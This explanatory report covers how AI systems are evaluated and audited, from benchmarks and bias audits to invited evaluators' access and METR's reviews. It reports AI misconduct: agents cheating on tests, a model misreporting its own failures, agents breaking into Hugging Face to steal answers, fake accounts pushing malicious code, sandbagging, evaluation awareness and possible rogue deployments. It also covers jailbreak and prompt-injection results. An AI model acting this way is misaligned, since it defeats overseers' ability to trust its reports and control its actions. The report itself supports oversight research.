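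A score of 65% still meant rejection or revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not produce an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

In November, Hong found that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. A company that used only the index to choose between them for research work would have missed a large difference.

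Combined rankings can hide differences between subjects too. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 points on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164.

Epoch's own-work test is closer to real employment than a multiple-choice exam, but it covers a few tasks at one organization and relies on staff judgement. The headline result also depends partly on the choice of tasks, since Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models master, the rest will always make AI look unready.

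### How often do agents cheat?

A model can also get a high score by cheating, for example by finding the answer key online or altering the program that grades it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. If evaluators don't notice, they may credit a model with a skill it lacks.

Gray Swan, a security start-up, began publishing rates of cheating in December 2026 in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It tested agents in 25 scenarios:

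| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top three and the bottom two is too large to depend on one or two scenarios. The order within the top three is less certain. If Gray Swan ran each of the 25 scenarios equally often, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%, and a model that always cheated in two would score 8%. Repeating the same scenarios thousands of times would not solve this, because it would not test the models in any new situations. Results for each scenario would show whether a model cheats occasionally everywhere or constantly in a few situations.

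### A government tests its rivals' models

CAISI has published evaluations of Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. The American models did better on most of them, with the widest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity.

CAISI also tested how easily the models could be misused. When it used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow instructions that an attacker had planted in their task. All these models are now out of date, so the figures are not a guide to current Chinese systems.

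CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, which promotes American industry. The White House had instructed it to study Chinese models, including how far they repeat Communist Party positions, and the Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Critics accused CAISI of portraying ordinary weaknesses of open models as a threat to national security.

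DeepSeek publishes its weights, so laboratories in other countries can check CAISI's technical findings by running similar tests, without having to trust the American government. CAISI also included gpt-oss, an American model with public weights, which partly answers the complaint that it compared open models with closed ones.

The choice of tests is easier to criticize. CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models. It had no matching test for American government narratives, so the result is evidence of a pro-Beijing slant but can't show which country's models are more politically biased overall.

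## How do researchers show harm in systems already in public use?

Once a system is on sale, outsiders can study it without the developer's help. To show that it can do something harmful, one example that others can reproduce is enough. To show that it does so often, researchers must know both the number of harmful results and the total number of results. To show that people were harmed as a result, they need evidence about those people.

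Researchers rely mainly on five methods:

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test set with known answers | How often the system is wrong, and for whom | How often users bring it such cases |
| Paired inputs that differ in one trait | That the trait changes the result | How much the difference matters in real use |
| Test accounts posing as a kind of user | What such a user could receive | How many real users behave like the account |
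| Sampling of live outputs | How common a kind of output is | What happens in private, and who was hurt |
| Expert grading of answers | Whether answers meet a professional standard | Whether readers believed or acted on them |

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) set the pattern for outside studies of commercial AI. It tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female.

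For the test, Buolamwini and Gebru needed photographs of people whose gender and skin type they knew. They found that 79.6% of the people in one existing collection and 86.2% in another had lighter skin, so they gathered portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. They classified each person's skin as lighter or darker, using a six-point scale from dermatology, and compared four groups: darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

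| Product | Errors, everyone | Errors, darker-skinned women | Errors, lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

IBM's product was right 88% of the time overall but wrong for 34.7% of darker-skinned women. A customer who knew only the overall figure could not have guessed this. The test included about 270 darker-skinned women, so the margin of error on the 34.7% is about 6 percentage points, and chance cannot explain the 34-point gap between them and lighter-skinned men.

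The study shows that the products performed worse for some groups on clear, formal portraits. It does not show how often they misjudged customers' photographs, which depends on who the customers photographed and how. It also did not test whether a system could recognize a particular person, which is what matters when police search for a suspect. A later audit retested the same companies' products.

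### Why both sides were right about COMPAS

Researchers can also build a test set from old predictions once they know what happened next. COMPAS is a program that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that its scores were biased against black defendants. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) explains how the reporters compared the scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years.

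The program's overall error rate was about the same for black and white defendants, but it made different kinds of mistakes. Among people who did not reoffend, it had labelled 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among people who did reoffend, it had labelled 48% of white defendants as low risk, compared with 28% of black defendants.

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, rejected the analysis. It argued that a high score meant nearly the same thing for both groups, since 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white defendants labelled higher risk reoffended.

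ProPublica and Northpointe calculated different percentages. ProPublica calculated what share of the people who did not reoffend had been flagged by the program, which is the false-positive rate. Northpointe calculated what share of the people the program flagged went on to reoffend. If one group reoffends at a higher rate, the program can treat the groups equally on Northpointe's measure and unequally on ProPublica's.

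As a simplified example, imagine two groups of 1,200 people, with reoffending rates of 50% and 40%. In both groups, 60% of the people the program flags reoffend, and it misses 35% of reoffenders.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 600 | 480 |
| Reoffenders the program flags (65%) | 390 | 312 |
| Everyone it flags (so that 60% reoffend) | 650 | 520 |
| People it flags who do not reoffend | 260 | 208 |
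| Everyone who does not reoffend | 600 | 720 |
| False-positive rate | 260 ÷ 600 = 43% | 208 ÷ 720 = 29% |

The program flags more people in group A because more of them reoffend, and 40% of those flags are mistakes. Group A also has fewer people who do not reoffend, so the mistakes fall on a smaller number of people. The general formula is:

- false-positive rate = [reoffending rate ÷ (1 − reoffending rate)] × [share of flags that are wrong ÷ share that are right] × share of reoffenders flagged

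If the last two terms are the same for both groups and the reoffending rates differ, the false-positive rates must differ too, unless the program makes no false flags. A court could make them equal by requiring a higher score to flag someone in group A. But then a flag would indicate a different likelihood of reoffending for each group, or the program would miss a larger share of reoffenders in one group.

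Statistics cannot determine which measure a court should care about. A judge has good reason to want "high risk" to mean the same for every defendant, but a defendant who would not have reoffended has good reason to object if his group is much more likely to be wrongly labeled high risk. The records also show arrests rather than crimes. If police are quicker to arrest black people for the same conduct, the data exaggerate the difference in reoffending, and some flags that look correct may reflect policing.

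ProPublica published its data, so others could check the work. *Predicting Crime*, a teaching case study, replicates the analysis from a public file of 7,214 defendants. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had mistakenly applied a two-year cut-off only to people who did not reoffend, and so kept too many reoffenders in the file. Correcting this lowered the overall reoffending rate from 45% to 36% but barely changed the false-positive rates, so ProPublica's main finding still held.

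Northpointe gave ProPublica the basics of its formula but kept the exact calculations secret. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* later inferred parts of the formula from public data. The results contradicted some of ProPublica's claims about how COMPAS works and suggested that scores may often be miscalculated. Without the formula, outsiders can measure unequal errors, but explaining them is much harder.

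### Changing one detail

Comparing groups can mislead if the groups differ in several ways. In Gender Shades, for example, one country's portraits might have had better lighting than another's. Paired inputs avoid this problem because the researcher sends the same request twice and changes only one trait.

Economists tested employers this way long before today's chatbots existed. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent out about 5,000 invented résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with names common among white Americans received about 50% more calls from employers than those with names common among black Americans.

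A researcher could test a letting agency's chatbot in the same way, by sending it 500 pairs of enquiries that are identical except that one is from "Jamal" and the other from "Greg". Suppose the replies are equally helpful in 440 pairs, less helpful to Jamal in 45, and less helpful to Greg in 15. If the name made no difference, the 60 unequal pairs should split roughly evenly. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 experiments, so the name almost certainly affects the replies.

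The 15 pairs in which Greg did worse show why small studies can mislead. A chatbot's answers vary between attempts, so one pair of contrasting screenshots proves very little. Researchers can measure this variation by also sending some pairs of identical messages. They should also try many names, because a name can suggest a person's age or social class as well as race.

The experiment would show that the name affects the chatbot's replies to these enquiries, but not how many tenants missed out on a flat, since some may not have wanted it and others may have telephoned instead.

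### Posing as a user in crisis

Some failures appear only over a long conversation or for a certain kind of user. A researcher can look for them by opening an account as, say, a 13-year-old and following a script. If the chatbot then explains how to hide an eating disorder from a parent, the researcher has shown that a child could receive that advice. The result is more convincing if several accounts receive similar advice and the script does not push harder than a real child would. Opening such accounts can break a company's terms of use, which exposes the researcher to legal risk.

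Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, ran more than 50,000 conversations in which simulated users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and measured 14 behaviours in the chatbots' replies, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). The tests covered 77 model versions, according to Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots* (2026).

Recent models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly or to reinforce delusions. But most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note, even when the user's distress should have been obvious. Many replies combined good and bad behaviour. Some recommended a crisis line and then supplied the note, so a grader who checked only for the crisis line would have passed them.

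Simulated users are useful only if they resemble real ones. Transluce worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to learn how people talk to their models. OpenAI and Anthropic searched their users' chats and sent Transluce anonymized patterns, without the conversations themselves. This probably made the simulations more realistic than Transluce could have made them alone, but Transluce also relied partly on information selected by the companies it was evaluating.

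The number of conversations limits what the study can show about rare failures. If Transluce divided them evenly, each model version had about 650. By a common rule of thumb, the highest plausible rate for a failure that never occurs in a test is 3 divided by the number of trials. A model that never encouraged suicide in 650 conversations could still do so in up to about 1 in 200 similar ones. These rates apply to simulated users in crisis, not to chatbot conversations in general, most of which are about other things.

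All three companies replied to Axios without disputing the findings. OpenAI said the report "shows encouraging progress" and that it had more work under way. Anthropic said such reports were useful for learning where its safeguards work, and Google said Gemini continued to improve. Transluce planned to release its evaluation tools by the end of 2026, which would let others examine how it wrote the simulated users and scored the AI systems' replies.

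### Journalists grade the news

Researchers ask experts to judge what can't be checked against an answer key, such as whether a summary of a war is misleading. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC had journalists grade AI assistants' answers about the news.

Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions came from audiences' real searches, such as "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?" The organizers hid the assistants' names from the 271 journalists who graded the 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing and context. The journalists also checked for opinion presented as fact and views wrongly attributed to the broadcaster. An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead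 a reader.

The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing issues were the most common, and an answer that cited no source counted as having a significant one. The 45% figure, which news reports widely repeated, is therefore not the share of answers that were false. The last column of the table comes from the counts in the study's appendix and leaves out misquotations.

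| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |
| All | 45% | 31% | 17% |

Gemini had by far the worst overall result but the fewest serious factual errors. Without Gemini, the share of answers with a significant issue falls from 45% to about 34%. The sourcing column is most relevant to readers who want to check where a claim came from, and the last column to those who just want the facts.

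The choice of questions also affected the result. Journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 48% of the answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The organizers did not pick questions to trip up the assistants, but each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, which few ordinary users would do.

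The broadcasters have a stake in the findings, because they compete with AI assistants for audiences and want more control over how AI companies use their work. Hiding the assistants' names prevented graders from favouring one company over another, but not from being harsh on AI in general. Staff checked that every significant issue had clear evidence, which was a good way to remove false alarms but less suited to finding errors that a grader had missed.

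The share of assistants' answers in the BBC's sample with a significant issue fell from 51% in its earlier round to 37% in the larger study. Some of this improvement may have come about because the larger study's organizers had to choose questions further in advance, so fewer concerned fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly.

Reuters asked the companies for comment, and its story in The Express Tribune (2025) relied on their earlier statements. Google had said it welcomed feedback on Gemini, and OpenAI and Microsoft had said they were trying to reduce invented information. Perplexity advertised 93.9% accuracy for one of its research modes, but the journalists had tested the default version.

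The companies have since replaced the models in the study. The EBU said in a press release that the broadcasters were looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis (EBU, 2025). In July 2026 the union was still using the 2025 figures (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). By then 10% of people in a large international survey were using chatbots for news.

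The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, ran a narrower test in 2026. They put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). One was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reported that the chatbots mostly corrected the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. These results are encouraging on propaganda, but they can't show whether assistants now cite their sources properly.

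### From a sample to a million posts

When a system's output is public, researchers can study what it produces for real users instead of inventing requests. They usually can't read everything, so they examine a sample and extrapolate.

Suppose a chatbot has published a million posts. A researcher picks 1,000 at random and finds that 50, or 5%, are harmful. The best estimate is that 50,000 of the million are harmful. The formula for a benchmark's margin of error works here too:

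- standard error = √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 1,000) = 0.69 percentage points
- 95% margin of error = 1.96 × 0.69 = 1.35 percentage points

The true share is therefore probably between 3.65% and 6.35%, or roughly 36,000 to 64,000 posts. With a sample of 10,000 and the same share of harmful posts, the range would shrink to about 46,000 to 54,000.

The calculation works only if every post had the same chance of selection. Suppose the researcher instead searches for the word "bikini", which appears in 100,000 of the million posts, and half of those are harmful. A sample of 1,000 search results would contain about 500 harmful posts. Applying that share to all million posts would give an estimate of 500,000, but the true total could be as low as 50,000, if no other posts are harmful. Reading more search results would not correct the estimate. The same problem arises when researchers collect the most popular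 posts, or examples that angry users have sent in.

Errors in the classifier, the software that sorts posts into harmful and harmless, can distort the estimate just as much. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful posts but also flags 5% of harmless ones. In the random sample of 1,000, it would flag 45 of the 50 harmful posts and about 48 of the 950 harmless ones. The researcher would count 93 harmful posts and estimate 93,000 in total, nearly twice the true number. As with a biased AI grader, the margin of error would not reveal the mistake.

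Researchers can correct for this if they check enough posts by hand to learn the classifier's error rates:

- true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of harmful posts caught − false-alarm rate)

Here, (0.0925 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) gives the correct 5%. False alarms matter more when the harm is rarer, because the software has more harmless posts to get wrong.

### How many sexualized images did Grok make?

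Estimates of this kind became front-page news in January 2026. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X, where it publicly posts images that users request. From late December 2025, users sent it large numbers of requests to undress women and children in real photographs, and three groups measured the results.

| Who measured | Images examined | Dates | What they counted | Share |
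|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, a European non-profit | 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | People in underwear, bikinis or similar | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit | 20,000, chosen at random | 29 December to about 8 January | Sexualized images of anyone | 65% |
| The New York Times | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% |

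CCDH estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), published in The New York Times, put the number at 1.8 million or more in nine days. The newspaper described its estimate as conservative. The totals are compatible because CCDH also counted images of men and children, covered a slightly longer period and used a broad definition that included swimwear.

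CCDH's main figure is based on 20,000 random images, so its margin of error is less than 1 percentage point. Its estimate for children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualized images of likely children in its sample and extrapolated to 23,338, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. If the software had also wrongly flagged one image in 400, about 50 of the 101 would be mistakes. CCDH reduced this risk by adding manual review, including for people who appeared to be under 18, according to Digital Watch's *Analysis reveals Grok generated 3 million sexualised images*.

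All three groups used AI models to sort the images and checked some by hand. Bouchaud (2026) of AI Forensics reports in *Grok Unleashed* that a check of 100 images confirmed Google Gemini's estimates of the share of images in each category. A check of that size can confirm a share of about half only to within 10 percentage points, but that is enough to rule out a large error. Bouchaud also reviewed the images of people who appeared to be 18 or younger and found 30 that showed young people, mostly girls, in minimal clothing. He notes that his collection was not exhaustive and does not claim that his results apply beyond it.

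These percentages don't show how many of the images depicted real people who had not consented. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that CCDH did not look at the requests, so its total mixes altered photographs of real women with pictures of people who don't exist. A doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin read a sample of about 500 posts and found that nearly three-quarters asked for nonconsensual images of real women or minors, according to The Guardian. That proportion can't be applied to CCDH's 3 million, because one sample contains images and the other contains posts, and the smaller sample may not be random.

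xAI and X did not respond to Conger and colleagues. X had already limited image requests to paying users and then barred requests to Grok's account for real people in revealing clothes. It stated publicly that it had "zero tolerance" for nonconsensual nudity. Musk had sued CCDH in 2023 over its earlier research on X. A court dismissed the case, and his appeal was pending when the Grok estimates came out.

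Estimates based on public posts can also miss harm that has moved out of public view. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that by 13 and 14 January, the share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal clothing had fallen below 10%. But Grok's own website and app would still make images that were far more explicit, including full nudity. Outsiders could show this by testing the website and app, but they could not count the images because users received them in private.

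### Who was hurt?

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, automatically monitors news about AI. It separates incidents, in which harm has happened, from hazards, in which it could happen. The OECD's *Grok AI Under Global Scrutiny for Generating Sexualized and Abusive Deepfake Content* (2026) classifies the Grok affair as an incident. This is easy to justify, because a sexual image of a real woman harms her as soon as it is made public without her consent. One woman replied to such an image of herself with "Immediately delete this".

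Even so, the number of images, 3 million, is not a count of victims, because some images show invented people and users often asked for several versions of the same photograph. The 20,000 images that Bouchaud collected came from about 8,500 users, and nobody has counted the people in them. To estimate the number of victims, researchers would have to identify altered photographs of real people and group the images by person, which would itself raise privacy problems.

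In the other cases, harm depends on how people respond to the output. A false news summary does damage if someone believes or acts on it, but the broadcasters' journalists graded answers without tracking readers. A wrong COMPAS score harms a defendant if a judge relies on it to keep him in jail. To measure that reliance, a researcher would need to compare judges' decisions about similar defendants with different scores.

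The link between a chatbot and harm is hardest to establish for mental health. Transluce's simulated users cannot come to harm, so its study is evidence only of how chatbots behave in a crisis. Families have sued OpenAI, Google and other companies after relatives discussed suicide with a chatbot and then killed themselves. To judge whether the chatbot contributed to a death, a court or researcher needs the full conversation, the person's medical history and evidence of what else was happening in their life. A study of whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides would also have to compare users with similar people who do not use them. The companies hold most of the conversations, and hospitals and families hold most of the other evidence.

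## What access do invited evaluators get, and who decides what they may publish?

Researchers with ordinary accounts can study how a released chatbot behaves, but they can't test an unreleased model or compare a company's safety claims with its internal records. Invited evaluators can do both if the developer lets them. In 2025 some had less than a week with a new model before its release, while in 2026 a team from METR worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. The developer usually reads the findings before publication and can remove confidential information. Under some agreements it can also block publication.

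### What each level of access can reveal

The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not specify the details. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a classification to define the term more precisely. It considers access to the model, information about it and time to evaluate it separately, because a company may be generous with one but not the others.

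An evaluator with no special access can test only the public product. These tests can show what customers can get from the model with its safeguards in place. But if the model refuses to explain how to attack a power company's network, the evaluator can't tell whether it is incapable of answering or its safeguards blocked the answer. Testing also starts only after the model is on sale, so any danger the evaluator finds has already reached the public.

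Black-box access before release is more useful, especially if the company removes the safeguards. The company can supply a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and switch off the filters that screen prompts and answers. It can also show the model's raw written reasoning. Evaluators can then distinguish a refusal from a lack of ability, and estimate how much the safeguards hold back. They can still miss dangerous abilities, because they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, hidden triggers that switch on a harmful behaviour.

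With grey-box access, the evaluator sees some of the model's internal workings and can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples the evaluator has chosen. Fine-tuning can bring out a skill that prompts alone would miss. If the model still fails a task afterwards, the evaluator has better evidence that the model can't do it.

A grey-box evaluator may also be able to read the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model that should always refuse a certain request answers "yes" once in 10,000 attempts. If a million people made the request, about 100 would get a "yes". A black-box evaluator who asks 1,000 times has a 90% chance of never seeing this answer (0.9999^1,000 = 0.905). A grey-box evaluator who can read the probabilities would see the 0.01% after asking once. Longer answers are harder to assess this way, because the harmful content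 may depend on hundreds of words.

White-box access lets an evaluator inspect the whole model, including watching and altering the numbers the network computes as it works. The evaluator can also look for signs that the model is deliberately doing badly on a test. In experiments on models with public weights, these methods have uncovered harmful behaviour that questioning alone had missed. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried them on a closed commercial model. Even with white-box access, evaluators can overlook a danger if they don't know what its internal signs look like.

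Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the UK's AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether newer Claude models behaved better because their training improved or because they recognized the evaluation.

To check whether a developer reports honestly on its own tests, evaluators need internal records, such as full test results, descriptions of the training data and logs of incidents. Access to the model, however extensive, can't show this. Some companies offer a statement instead of records. When METR evaluated GPT-5, OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. This is some evidence, since OpenAI would be embarrassed if the statement were exposed as false, but METR could not verify it. Records also have gaps where the company never collected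 the evidence.

### How much access does the Code of Practice require?

Charnock and colleagues combine these forms of access into three levels. At level 1, evaluators get black-box access with the safeguards removed, some information and at least 20 business days. Level 2 adds grey-box access and a detailed description of the company's test methods. Level 3 adds white-box access, full internal reports and more than 20 business days. They suggest level 1 for minor updates and level 2 for models much more capable than their predecessors. They argue that leading developers could already offer level 2 without serious security risks.

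Charnock and colleagues regard level 1 as the minimum under the Code, but this reading is open to dispute. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the Code lists a model's internal activations and gradients among the examples of adequate access, and Charnock and colleagues reserve full access to these for level 3. A company that gave evaluators only level 1 access would therefore comply on one reading and might fall short on another.

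Deep access is of little use without enough time for testing. In one to three weeks, evaluators can usually run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they have little time to write new tests or repeat failed ones. In 2025, Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the Code's norm is four working weeks. Even when the evaluator is skilled, a finding of "no dangerous behaviour" after a few days is weak evidence.

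### Who has the last word on publication?

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked eight developers about outside evaluations of one recent model from each company. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba gave no information on this subject.

| Company | Deepest access for outsiders | Longest time before release | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An early version of the model | Not given | The evaluator, after company review |
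| OpenAI | No filters or refusal training | 2 to 3 weeks | The evaluator, after company review of pre-release tests |
| Google DeepMind | No filters | 3 to 5 weeks | The company |
| xAI | No filters or refusal training | More than 5 weeks | The evaluator, after company review |
| Z.ai | No filters or refusal training | Not given | The evaluator, without approval, after release |

Evaluators who independently tested OpenAI's model after its release could publish without the company's approval. Those who tested it before release had signed confidentiality agreements, so they needed permission. OpenAI also wrote summaries of evaluators' findings and asked the evaluators to confirm that the summaries were factually accurate. It agreed the wording of excerpts in its system cards with the evaluator but had the final say.

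A company that chooses which parts of an evaluation to quote can mislead readers even when every word it quotes is true. Suppose an evaluator writes that a model succeeded in three of 20 attempts, and that there was no time to try stronger methods. If the company quotes only the first half, it reports the result accurately, but its readers will think the test was more thorough than it was. A reader who finds an outside evaluation in a model report should therefore look for the evaluator's own version.

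METR published its full report on GPT-5 after some redactions. Sato, a METR employee, listed them in an online discussion: details of OpenAI's assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He said none of them had affected METR's conclusions. A list like this lets readers know what kind of evidence is missing.

Google DeepMind's evaluators had less control over how the public learned of their work. They chose their own methods but gave their data and analyses to the company, whose staff rated the severity of the results and wrote the reports. Google did not name the evaluators individually, so outsiders can't easily ask them whether they agreed with the ratings.

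The survey relies partly on the companies' own answers. xAI's claim that it gave evaluators more than five weeks of access (25 business days) is hard to reconcile with the findings of Charnock and colleagues, who reviewed public documents and found no leading developer that had given more than 20 business days. xAI may have given more access than it had made public, but it did not name its evaluators, so outsiders cannot ask them to confirm the claim.

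### METR's report on four companies

METR has worked under several of these arrangements, and its publications show how much the terms can vary. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. They also shared non-public information, such as how their staff used the models.

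According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's announcement, METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could release, but they had no editorial control over the public report.

The conclusion was unwelcome enough to suggest that this worked. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. METR did not find that agents could take over a company. Readers can't fully judge how plausible a rogue deployment was without the evidence the companies withheld.

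### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, usually with more information than the public has. For a review in October 2025, it received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work, and found that the report generally presented the evidence clearly.

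The next review was much more critical. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. In May, METR (2026) agreed but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. The sample was too small and the questions too crude to show much about the risk, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's report, but accepted it because of other evidence that had appeared since, including METR's own tests of the model.

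METR criticized a company whose cooperation it needed, which is a good sign of independence. But the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. This limits how much the review can reassure the public.

Anthropic could redact any passage of a review published on 20 October, or veto the entire review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose these terms in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their work relatively lightweight, because they saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after its feedback but did not change their conclusions.

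A veto that appears unused can still mislead readers. If a company allows ten favourable reviews and blocks an eleventh, the public sees only the ten and has no way of knowing the eleventh exists. There is no evidence that Anthropic has blocked any of METR's work, and METR expected different terms in future.

### The evidence that Anthropic redacted

In its most extensive work at Anthropic, METR assessed how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use.

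They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Its measurements varied with the method:

| Measurement | Rate since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
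| Same index, with other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |

At 1.1 times, Anthropic would be moving only slightly faster than before, and at 2.9 times it would make nearly three years of its former progress in one. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gives a rate about twice that of a year ago but omits that METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks.

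Readers can't properly check how METR settled on its figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could share its main conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Under the agreement, METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

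The public still learned something through METR's access that it could not have learned from Anthropic. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had described the boost that AI gave its research as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

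The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader could equally have taken it to mean 1.3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had warned in September about relying on verdicts without evidence. In her personal essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. While they are still working out which checks to do, other researchers need to see the evidence to find mistakes and improve the methods.

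### Investigating an incident at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. The Decoder reported that METR then called for companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigation. METR soon had a chance to do such an investigation or review itself.

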